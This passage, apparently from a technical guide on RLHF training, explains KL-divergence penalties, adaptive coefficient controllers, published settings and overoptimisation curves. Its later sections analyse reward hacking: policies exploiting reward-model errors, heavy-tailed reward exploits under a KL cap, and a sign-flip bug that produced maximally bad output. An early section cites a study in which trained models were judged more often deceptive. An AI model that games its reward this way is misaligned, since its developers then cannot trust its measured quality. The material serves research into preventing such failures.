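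Ziegler and colleagues' controller would have needed about 255 updates to climb from 0.05 to 7.76, in a run of only about 430. PID control with these gains can therefore deal with a sudden rise much sooner, but a single faulty measurement can also do much more harm.

As a check, Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with a fixed β. Although the divergence then varied between model sizes, the main behavioural results were very similar. Controlling the KL made the comparison cleaner but did not change the conclusion in this case.

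#### Is 0.15 per token or per response?

Hollinsworth and colleagues state the target without a unit, but the behaviour of their models suggests an average per token. Sorting responses into categories can only reduce the divergence between two models, so a change in the category shares gives a minimum for the divergence per response. In one run of the 8-billion-parameter model, an automated judge labelled 47 percent of the reference model's responses as deceptive, and 74 percent of the policy's. The minimum is then

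0.74 · log(0.74/0.47) + 0.26 · log(0.26/0.53) = 0.15 nats per response

If 0.15 were the limit per response, this shift alone would have used all of it, and the wording and format could not have changed as well. Yet the trained Llama models also picked up stock endings such as "Would you like additional information?", and the smallest Qwen model began nearly every response with "Unfortunately". The minimum is approximate because the shares come from only 200 test prompts, but a per-token average fits the evidence much better. A 100-token response would then have a divergence of about 15 nats.

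#### The same number with a moving reference

*Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026) also uses a KL target of 0.15, explicitly per token. Pixelis is an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and videos using tools such as zooming and object tracking. During reinforcement learning, a PID controller adjusts β to keep the average KL from the SFT model near this target.

After that stage, the model continues to learn from unlabelled test questions, and the controller keeps the KL between 0.10 and 0.20. The reference in this test-time stage is a moving average of the policy, and each update moves the average 1 percent of the way towards the current policy. If the policy moves steadily in one direction, the average trails it by about 100 updates. Since the stage lasts 8,000 updates, this KL range limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far it can eventually move from the SFT model.

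| Study | Target | Approximate KL per token | Measured from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, one sentiment experiment | 8 nats per 24-token response | 0.33 | Frozen language model |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.15, if the target is per token | Frozen SFT model |
| Zhou, reinforcement learning | 0.15 per token | 0.15 | Frozen SFT model |
| Zhou, learning at test time | 0.10 to 0.20 per token | 0.10 to 0.20 | Moving average of the policy |

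At test time, the median KL was about 0.16 and the 95th percentile about 0.19, while accuracy rose from 73.0 to 76.5 percent. When Zhou removed the KL control, the divergence rose above 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. This is good evidence that some KL control was necessary in that setting, where the model was learning from its own majority votes, but it does not show that 0.15 is the best value.

### When the penalty takes over

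An adaptive coefficient can also damage a run. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter model on conversations that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. They set β with the controller of Ziegler and colleagues, starting at 0.05. Partway through, the reward began to fall. They attributed this to the policy having moved so far from the reference that the KL penalty dominated the reward.

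The controller's slow response helps explain this failure. Suppose the KL jumps to 20 nats while β is 0.05, so the penalty is 1 reward point. If the KL stays there for 105 updates, β doubles three times to 0.4 and the penalty grows to 8 points. When responses differ by only a point or two in reward, most of the gradient then comes from the penalty, and the policy loses useful changes along with harmful ones. β starts to fall only once the KL is below the target, and halving it takes about 35 updates.

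The evidence for blaming the controller is limited, and the comparison used only one small model and one random seed. Without any KL penalty, PPO reached a higher reward at a much higher divergence, but Zhu and colleagues also saw instability in runs without the controller. In their other experiments, PPO was more stable with larger models.

Their own method fits the policy's log probabilities to a target built from the reference model and the estimated benefit of each token. Instead of a controller, it uses a fixed coefficient to set how far that target lies from the reference. In their tests, this gave steadier training and a clear trade-off between reward and KL. But it does not hold the run to a chosen divergence, so the developer still has to find the coefficient by trial.

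When a controlled run loses reward, plotting the penalty, β · KL, beside the reward model's score can help explain the loss. If the penalty rises as the score falls, the controller is a likely cause. Capping β, starting from a higher β or lowering the learning rate can help, although a cap may keep the controller from reaching its target.

### Limiting the reward score instead

The same method can hold a run to a chosen reward score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried to stop training from pushing scores past the point where quality peaks. They trained a GPT-2 model on everyday dialogue with two scores, one for overlap with a human reply and one for matching its intent. They measured quality with a separate set of automatic text measures instead of human judgement.

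The researchers first looked for the pair of scores at which this quality measure peaked. Because the two scores were correlated, the peak for one depended on the other, so tuning each separately could give the wrong thresholds. They then trained policies to reach the thresholds without going past them, using Lagrange multipliers as weights on the two scores.

Suppose quality peaks when a score reaches 0.6. While the score is below 0.6, the score's weight rises and training pushes the score up. Above 0.6, the weight falls, and if it becomes negative, training pushes the score back down. Under an ordinary KL penalty, a higher score still improves the objective whenever the extra reward exceeds the added KL penalty.

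The multipliers need limits, or one score could outweigh everything else. The original method passed them through a tanh function, which keeps them between −1 and 1. A 2025 reimplementation clips them instead. When the tanh's input is 2, the multiplier is 0.96, and a small change in the input moves the multiplier by only 7 percent as much. A multiplier near its limit is therefore slow to fall after the score has passed its threshold. A clipped multiplier moves away from the limit at full speed as soon as the error changes sign.

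Finding the thresholds normally requires training runs that go past the peak and a quality measure that can detect it. To avoid separate runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the thresholds during a single run, using a gradient-free method. This search still requires the quality measure, and a new reward model needs new thresholds. Like a reward floor, a score threshold doesn't limit divergence, so it can complement a KL limit but not replace it.

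### Stopping and rolling back

The simplest way to enforce a KL ceiling is to measure the divergence from π_ref at regular intervals, stop training when it exceeds the ceiling, and keep the last checkpoint below it. This needs no controller and works with any training algorithm. As with any bound, however, the policy may diverge in ways that add little reward before it reaches the ceiling. Zhu and colleagues found that PPO without a KL penalty learned as quickly as their own method but achieved lower reward at the same divergence. Combining a ceiling with a modest fixed penalty is therefore likely to give a better final policy than a ceiling alone.

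Noise in the KL estimate can stop a run too early. Suppose the log-ratios of single responses have a standard deviation of 8 nats, and each check uses 512 responses. The standard error is then about 0.35 nats. If the true KL is 9.5 and the ceiling is 10, about 8 percent of checks will exceed the ceiling by chance. Requiring two consecutive checks on independent samples to exceed the ceiling reduces the chance of a false stop to about 0.6 percent for each pair of checks.

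When the KL jumps suddenly, the developer can roll back to an earlier checkpoint, change the setting that seems responsible and resume training. Resuming with nothing changed may repeat the jump. The restored state should include the optimiser's running averages and the controller's β or accumulated error, because a controller that built up a large penalty during the jump would otherwise apply it to the restored policy, where it is no longer needed.

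Many libraries can also stop an update early if the KL grows too large, but they usually measure this KL only from the old policy, the one before the update. In Stable-Baselines3, a general reinforcement learning library, PPO ends its passes over the current batch when the estimated KL between the new and old policies exceeds 1.5 times a setting called `target_kl`. Older versions of TRL, Hugging Face's library for tuning language models, had a similar `target_kl` setting and a separate `target` setting for the controller that limits distance from the reference. The KL limit δ in TRPO also applies to a single update, as does the adaptive penalty in the original PPO paper, which doubles its coefficient when the KL from the old policy is well above a target and halves it when the KL is well below.

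None of these per-update limits caps the total divergence from the reference model. For two normal distributions of equal spread, the KL grows with the square of the distance between their means, so ten steps of 0.01 nats each in the same direction produce a total KL of 1 nat, and a hundred produce 100 nats. The total grows more slowly when the steps vary in direction.

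## Choosing the coefficient or the bound

A controller can hold the policy at a target divergence, but the developer still has to choose the target. The best guide is a plot of response quality against KL. Quality usually rises at first, then falls once the policy gains reward mainly by exploiting the reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of this curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

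### How quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people, because human judgements at every stage of many runs would have cost too much. This "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, scored pairs of responses, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, set a tenth aside for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy, usually a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model after supervised fine-tuning, against one proxy at a time. During this optimisation, they used the gold model only to evaluate the policy.

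They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which needs no training: the reference model writes n responses and the proxy picks the best. With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of KL(π ‖ π_ref), the researchers fitted the mean gold score R with two formulas:

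best-of-n: R = d · (α_bon − β_bon · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α_RL − β_RL · log d)

R is zero for the reference model and is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. The α and β terms are constants fitted to the data. β_bon and β_RL describe how quickly the gold score falls behind as the policy moves away from the reference. They are not penalty coefficients, which are also written as β.

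The formulas use d because reward near the reference grows roughly with the square root of KL. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had already seen this in the scores of the reward model they trained against. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the reference.

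#### Finding the peak

The gold score peaks where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α_bon − 2β_bon · d, so the peak is at

d = α_bon / (2β_bon)

and the score there is α_bon² / (4β_bon). (A chart caption in the paper gives α_bon / (2β_bon) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α_RL − β_RL · log d − β_RL, which puts the peak at

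d = exp(α_RL/β_RL − 1)

with a score of β_RL · d. Take α_RL = 1 and β_RL = 0.4, which are illustrative values. The peak is then at d = e^1.5 = 4.48, or about 20 nats, and the gold score there is 1.79.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 8.94 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

The gold score changes slowly with KL near its peak. Under this formula, whatever the two constants are, a policy at half the peak's KL has 95 percent of the peak score, and one at a quarter of the peak's KL has 85 percent. A policy at four times the peak's KL has only 61 percent.

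The position of the peak is hard to predict because it depends exponentially on the ratio of the constants. If β_RL were 0.36 instead of 0.40, the peak would move from 20 to 35 nats. A developer who extrapolates from early checkpoints could easily misjudge its position.

#### What moves the peak

With larger proxies, α_RL stayed about the same while β_RL fell smoothly, so quality peaked at a larger KL and reached a higher level. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered much less, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. Against the same proxy, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, and the larger one gained less because it started from a better level.

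These are averages over many prompts, and the scores for single prompts are erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response the proxy ranked highest among ten was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The top-ranked response among 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, and the top-ranked response among 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

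Real labelers sometimes prefer responses that only look good, but the synthetic set-up also leaves out this source of error because the gold model's labels define what is good. Gao and colleagues list this as the study's main limitation. It means real quality could peak earlier than a gold score does.

### Best-of-n as a yardstick

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

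To derive the formula, let u be the share of the reference's responses to a prompt that score below a given response. Under the reference, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Under best-of-n, it has density n · u^(n−1), so the log-ratio is log n + (n − 1) · log u. The average of log u under best-of-n is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation assumes that no two responses tie. If the reference often repeats the same answer, the true divergence is smaller.

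The formula gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. A policy at 10 nats is therefore as far from the reference, measured by KL, as the distribution produced by picking the best of 60,000 reference responses.

At the same KL, a model trained with reinforcement learning will not usually be as good as best-of-n. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, performance under reinforcement learning peaked and declined at far higher KL than under best-of-n. Best-of-n only selects among responses sampled from the reference model. Each step of reinforcement learning updates the model produced by the previous step, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

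Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimised. The same KL can correspond to very different changes in behaviour. Suppose the reference opens half its responses with "Sure" and half with "Certainly". A policy that always opens with "Sure" but is otherwise unchanged has a KL of about 0.69 nats from the reference, and its responses are no better. If the reference is evenly split between "yes" and "no" on a factual question, a policy that always gives the correct answer has the same KL.

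The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. A KL value taken from a best-of-n curve is therefore a poor bound for a PPO run.

### Does the penalty do more than early stopping?

In one set of experiments, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the run level off sooner but did not change the curve of gold score against KL, so its effect on the gold score was like stopping an unpenalised run early. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. The researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

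They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the drift from the reference, and they could not explain why that seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty did. If the result holds for a given training recipe, the coefficient matters only because it affects the KL at which the run ends. A penalty is then useful in practice because it makes the KL level off, so exactly when the run stops matters less.

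#### Replications

The rise and fall itself has replicated well. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it with the open OPT models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of methods such as direct preference optimisation.

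In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter open policy and flipped a quarter of the preference labels to make it more realistic. With a single proxy of 44 million parameters, stopping the gold score from falling required a coefficient of 0.2, which greatly reduced quality. A coefficient of 0.01 gave the best final gold score, though it did not completely prevent overoptimisation. Choosing a coefficient that prevents any decline may therefore make the penalty too strong.

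Coste and colleagues then replaced the proxy with five reward models trained from different random seeds. They scored each response by the lowest of the five scores, or by the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. With either rule, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimisation, with no notable loss of performance. Changing only the reward therefore changed the right coefficient by a factor of 20.

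#### Contrary results

Some results make the penalty look more useful than it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports a sweep in which coefficients of 0 and 2 both did poorly, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. This is consistent with the early-stopping account, because an unpenalised run of fixed length may go past its peak. It also shows that removing the penalty is risky if nobody is watching for the peak.

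Other work suggests that some restraints work better than a KL penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalised the squared size of the reward gradient instead. They reasoned that a policy exploiting an error often sits on a sharp peak, where small changes in the policy would lose much of the reward. In their RLHF experiments, this gave a higher GPT-judged win rate than a KL penalty. Their theory assumes continuous actions, so the evidence for language models is experimental. If the result generalises, the quality available at a given KL depends on how the developer restrains the policy, and a developer who sweeps only the KL coefficient will not find the best policy.

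Quality can also decline when the reward comes from an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, describes training on mathematics and on instructions that a program can verify. Lower coefficients produced more divergence, which usually came with a lower average over all benchmarks, even though scores on the trained tasks improved. However, in one set of runs that added a reward model's scores to the automatic reward, the largest KL divergence coincided with the highest average.

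### Published settings

Published coefficients are hard to compare because developers scale rewards differently. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their scores. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes whitening the scores (shifting and rescaling them to a standard spread), partly to balance them against the penalty. InstructGPT's developers shifted their scores so that human demonstrations averaged zero, but did not rescale them. Bai and colleagues used the raw score.

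*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates human feedback with language models, reports different coefficients for real and simulated feedback. It notes that suitable values depend on the reward scale and when training stops. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) finds that a lower coefficient helped when training with 70-billion-parameter reward models but not with smaller ones. That fits Gao and colleagues' finding that quality peaks later with larger reward models.

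Recipes for checkable tasks increasingly use GRPO. The Allen Institute for AI kept a KL term in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and removed it in *Olmo 3* (2025), reporting that this allowed less restricted updates without causing overoptimisation or instability. Several research recipes from 2026 keep a small penalty, including *Paved with True Intents* (2026), on safety classification, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026). *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) omits the penalty because the reward is exact, and the *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026), on a vision-language model, describes a short run that drifted little without one.

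| Recipe | Setting | Reward scale or algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 24-token continuations | KL target of 6 nats (descriptive) or 10 nats (positive) per response | Mean 0, variance 1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries of up to 75 tokens | β = 0.1 (news) or 0.03 (Reddit) | Mean 0, variance 1 |
| InstructGPT | β = 0.02 | Shifted, not rescaled |
| Bai and colleagues | β = 0.001, with KL typically under 100 | Raw score, in log odds |
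| *Llama 2* | β = 0.01 (7B and 13B) or 0.005 (34B and 70B) | Whitened |
| *AlpacaFarm* | β = 0.02 (human feedback) or 0.002 (simulated) | Advantages normalised over each batch |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | β = 0.05, or 0.0325 with 70B reward models | Range varies between reward models |
| *Tulu 3*, 8B | β = 0.05 | 10 if correct, 0 if not; advantages normalised |
| *Tulu 3*, 70B | β = 0.07 in a table, 0.7 in the text | As for 8B |
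| *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 32B | β = 0.1 | GRPO |
| *Olmo 3* | No KL term | GRPO without division by the standard deviation |
| *Leum-VL Technical Report* | No penalty; measured KL below 0.3 over 150 steps | GRPO with division by the standard deviation |
| *Paved with True Intents* | β = 0.001, up to 512 tokens | GRPO |
| *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* | β = 0, up to 3,072 tokens | Exact check of the answer |
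| *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* | β = 0.002, up to 512 tokens | Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO with less normalisation |
| *Mind the Domain Gap* | β = 0.01, up to 16,384 tokens | GRPO |

The two values for the larger Tülu model differ by a factor of ten, so anyone copying that recipe should check the released code.

Many of these coefficients are too small to determine where the policy ends up. In Bai and colleagues' recipe, a divergence of 100 nats reduces the reward by only 0.1 points. They write that the penalty probably had very little effect during most of training and may have been unnecessary. With whitened rewards and β = 0.01, the optimum under the Gaussian formula is at about 5,000 nats, and a normal run ends long before reaching it. The learning rate and the number of steps then mostly determine how far the policy moves, so copying β without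 them does not reproduce the limit.

For checkable tasks, it helps to divide the reward difference between correct and wrong answers by the KL coefficient β. The result is how many nats of KL divergence a correct answer can offset. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu run, this is 10/0.05, or 200 nats. With GRPO, if half the responses to a prompt are correct, dividing by the standard deviation makes the reward difference 2. A correct answer then offsets 50 nats at β = 0.04, a value that *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites as common, and 2,000 nats at β = 0.001. Averaging the loss over tokens does not change these figures as long as the code averages the reward and KL terms in the same way.

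The effect of a given KL coefficient depends on response length. Suppose the policy diverges by 0.02 nats per token. A 500-token response then has a divergence of 10 nats, and at β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.01 units of reward. A 10,000-token response has a divergence of 200 nats, and at β = 0.01 the penalty is 2 units, which equals the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. The second coefficient is ten times the first, but the penalty is 200 times as large because the response is also 20 times as long.

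### A procedure for setting the limit

The published values are useful starting points for a search, but the developer still has to find the peak for the task at hand.

#### Fix the reward scale

With a learned reward model, the developer can score the reference's responses to a fixed set of prompts, then normalize rewards by subtracting the mean of those scores and dividing by their standard deviation. Both values should stay fixed throughout the run. If the standard deviation is recomputed on each batch, the penalty per nat, measured in the reward model's original units, changes whenever the spread of rewards changes.

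*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* measured how many successful groups of responses a small model needed in order to learn. With a penalty of β = 1 and normalisation by the group's standard deviation, the model needed about as many as with neither, so the effects of the penalty and the normalisation roughly cancelled out.

#### Run a short sweep

A run with a weak penalty passes through a wide range of divergences, so its checkpoints trace most of the curve of quality against KL. Two or three more runs, each with a coefficient about three times the last, show whether the penalty changes that curve. If the checkpoints from all the runs lie on the same curve, the early-stopping result holds for this recipe, and the developer only has to choose a divergence. If one coefficient gives better quality at the same KL, that coefficient is worth keeping.

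The β that looks best in a 200-step sweep may be far too weak for a 2,000-step run, because the policy has more time to drift from the reference model. The KL at which quality peaks is more likely to be similar in both runs, so plotting quality against KL is useful.

Running the sweep on a smaller policy can save compute, because the two policies of different sizes that Gao and colleagues tested peaked at nearly the same KL. But Bai and colleagues found smaller policies harder to train stably, probably because their reward models were trained almost entirely on responses from a 52-billion-parameter model. The result should therefore be checked on the full-size policy.

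#### Try other strengths at decoding time

Decoding-time realignment, which Liu, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024), lets a developer try several strengths after training only one policy. It mixes the reference and the tuned policy:

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1−λ) · π(y | x)^λ

If π is the optimum for reward r and coefficient β, it is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). The mixture π_ref^(1−λ) · π^λ is then proportional to π_ref · exp(λr/β), which is the optimum for a coefficient of β/λ. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference, and 1 gives the tuned policy. Mixing a policy trained at β = 0.1 with the reference can approximate a policy trained at 0.2 with λ = 0.5, or one trained at 0.05 with λ = 2.

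The formula holds in the earlier example, where the reference model writes A, B and C with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The optimum at β = 1 is 28, 38 and 34 percent. Squaring each of these probabilities, dividing by the corresponding reference probability and rescaling gives 7, 27 and 66 percent, which is the optimum at β = 0.5.

For real responses, the mixture is only an approximation. The code combines the two models' scores for each next token, λ times the policy's plus 1 − λ times the reference's, so it ignores how one token affects the reward available later. Generation also takes about twice as much compute because both models must run. Since trained policies usually fall short of the optimum, λ = 2 does not reliably show what training at half the coefficient would produce. The method is best for narrowing the range. The developer can then measure the KL of each mixture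 and retrain at the one or two most promising strengths.

#### Plot held-out quality against KL

The quality measure must be one that training does not optimise. The most direct choice is to have people compare the policy's outputs with the reference model's. Bai and colleagues also used a check that needs no further human comparisons. They split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised the policy against one and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model scored the policy lower than the first did. They warn that the two models may share errors, so agreement does not prove that quality is still rising.

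The plot should also include tasks outside the training set. Some of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu runs reached 89.4 percent on a test of school mathematics, compared with 87.6 percent for the released model, but tended to do worse on other tasks. The developers evaluated a checkpoint every 100 steps and chose one based on its scores on harder mathematics and instruction following.

Sampling error limits how precisely a developer can locate the KL divergence at which the win rate peaks. Suppose checkpoints at 5, 10, 20 and 40 nats beat the reference in 58, 63, 64 and 60 percent of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons each, every figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The one-point difference between 10 and 20 nats is within that error, so the developer should prefer 10.

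#### Set the limit below the peak

Half the KL at which measured quality peaks is a reasonable default. By Gao and colleagues' formula, it loses about 5 percent of the improvement available at the peak, and it leaves room for error in locating the peak and for faults that the quality measure misses. The developer can use this KL as a controller's target or as a stopping rule, or can choose the coefficient whose run levelled off at it. If quality was still rising at the largest KL in the sweep, the peak is beyond that point, and the sweep doesn't show how far.

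#### Repeat the search when the recipe changes

A new reward model is the clearest reason to repeat the sweep, as the results with ensembles and larger reward models show. A new starting model is another reason. When the Tülu developers started from an SFT model instead of one already tuned on preferences, training reached the same reward at the same β but with a larger KL. New prompts can change the spread of rewards, and with longer responses, the same limit in nats per response allows less KL per token on average.

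If quality peaks too early to be useful, collecting new comparisons may help more than adjusting the limit. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would add β_RL · d · log k to the gold score. This assumes the fitted constants stay the same in every round and the distances add up, neither of which they tested. Bai and colleagues tested a version of the idea by training one policy on their original comparisons and another on an equal number that included responses from later policies. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy.

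## What a divergence limit fails to prevent

KL divergence measures how unlikely a change in behaviour is under the reference model, whether or not the change is harmful. Suppose the limit is 10 nats, and the reference model answers a question about a medicine with the right dose 90 percent of the time and a dangerous dose 10 percent of the time. A policy that always gives the dangerous dose has a divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, so the limit allows it. The limit rules out a policy that keeps the original mix of doses but ends every answer with a harmless rhyme that the reference model would add once in a billion tries, because that policy has a divergence of 20.7 nats.

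### The sign-flip bug

The sign-flip bug that Ziegler and colleagues introduced while reorganising their code shows the same thing in a real run. They write that flipping the reward alone would usually produce incoherent text. Because the KL penalty's sign flipped too, the pull towards the reference presumably survived, which left the objective

−r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

If the reward's sign is flipped while the KL penalty still keeps the policy close to the reference, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(−r/β), so it favours the worst-rated text that the reference would plausibly write. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports a bug that had this effect and describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

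If rewards are normally distributed, the optimum for −r is as far from the reference as the optimum for r, because the divergence, σ²/(2β²), depends on the rewards only through their spread. A chart of the KL could therefore look the same for the faulty run as for the intended one. The labelers could see what the model was writing but had no way to stop the run, and the researchers were asleep while it continued. The researchers later suggested giving labelers an equivalent of the cord Toyota workers can pull to halt an assembly line.

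### Rewards with heavy tails

A KL limit can also fail when the reward is mostly right, if the reward's rare errors are large enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward U as the true quality V plus an error X. The effect on V of training to maximise U depends on how quickly extreme values become rare.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(sx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every s > 0. Power laws such as 1/x² are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

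For a heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy has a mean reward above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen positive number. Their proof picks a threshold t and raises the share of responses that score above t to g/t, keeping the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold the same. Those responses score at least t each, so they add about g or more to the mean. The divergence is roughly

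(g/t) · log [(g/t) / P(reward above t)]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

Suppose that P(reward above t) = 1/t² for every t above 1. The mean reward is then 2, and responses above any threshold t average 2t. The reference scores above 1,000 once in a million responses. Raising that share to 1 percent gives a divergence of

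0.01 · log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.999999) = 0.082 nats

and adds about 20 to the mean reward, because 1 percent of responses now average 2,000. A higher threshold gives the same gain for less divergence:

| Threshold | Share of responses above it | KL (nats) | Gain in mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 20 |

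If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.082 nats could raise the mean reward by at most 0.4. Raising it by 20 would require at least 200 nats.

When the extreme scores come from errors, the other responses are no better than before, so average quality hardly changes while the proxy reward rises sharply. The result carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished response. A policy can multiply the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on that response's reward, without using any divergence on other changes.

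#### When the errors have light tails

If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty helps. Kwa and colleagues show that the optimal policy's mean quality then rises without limit as β approaches zero, provided quality itself has no upper limit. The formula for the optimum suggests why, since its factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If quality V and error X are independent under the reference, the policy's quality is therefore the same as if the reward contained no error.

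Some of the divergence still comes from raising the error, which doesn't improve quality. If quality V and error X are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, then at β = 0.5 quality rises by 2 and the divergence is 4 nats. An error-free reward would achieve the same improvement with 2 nats.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. In their counterexample, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all the highest proxy scores go to responses in that middle range. As the required score rises, the mean quality of the responses that reach it therefore approaches 1 instead of continuing to improve. The paper gives this limit as 0, but within the middle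 range, responses with quality near 1 are the most likely to reach a high score.

#### What tests of reward models found

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on the Llama texts were close to normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens included an outlier that left the result ambiguous.

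Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.2377, against an average of 0.3329 for the chat model's own text, and the chat model's log probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this sequence 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and its mean reward would rise by 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329), or 0.019. (The paper gives 0.0257, which would require an average of −0.3329.) If the reward had a heavy tail, a divergence that large could have allowed an enormous gain.

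These tests suggest that heavy tails were not a problem for the two models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text and the tests measured the tails of the reward, not of its error. Gao and colleagues had still seen quality fall as the proxy reward rose. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happened because errors depend on quality, though they note that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

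Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes heavy tails but can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, the agent would have no incentive to increase its largest gains or reduce its largest losses.

#### A finite cap and a penalty

Kwa and colleagues argue that when rewards are heavy-tailed, training is more likely to fail to improve quality under a KL cap than under a KL penalty. Under a penalty, training could find a low-KL policy that exploits errors, but they think reward and divergence are more likely to both keep growing, which leaves room for quality to grow too. Under a cap, or a controller with a fixed KL target, the policy has to divide a limited divergence between better responses and exploits. They consider a hypothetical policy that can adjust its quality, how often it exploits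 an error and how severe the exploit is. Once the reward is large, this policy can raise it most by giving up quality to make room for more severe exploits.

In the 1/t² example, a cap of 1 nat allows at most 9.5 percent of responses to score above 1,000, which gives a mean reward of about 190. Raising the threshold to a million lowers that share only to 4.3 percent and increases the mean reward to about 85,000. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, using the same nat to improve quality might add one or two points.

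The argument is informal and depends on the optimiser finding ever more extreme errors. It is consistent with the earlier example, in which a bound held a faulty string to about 6 percent of responses. The bound still limits how often the policy exploits an error, but exploiting it uses up divergence that could have improved the other responses.

### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

Some researchers have proposed a divergence that rises faster when a response is very unlikely under the reference. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend chi-squared (χ²) divergence:

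χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = average over the policy's responses of [π/π_ref − 1]

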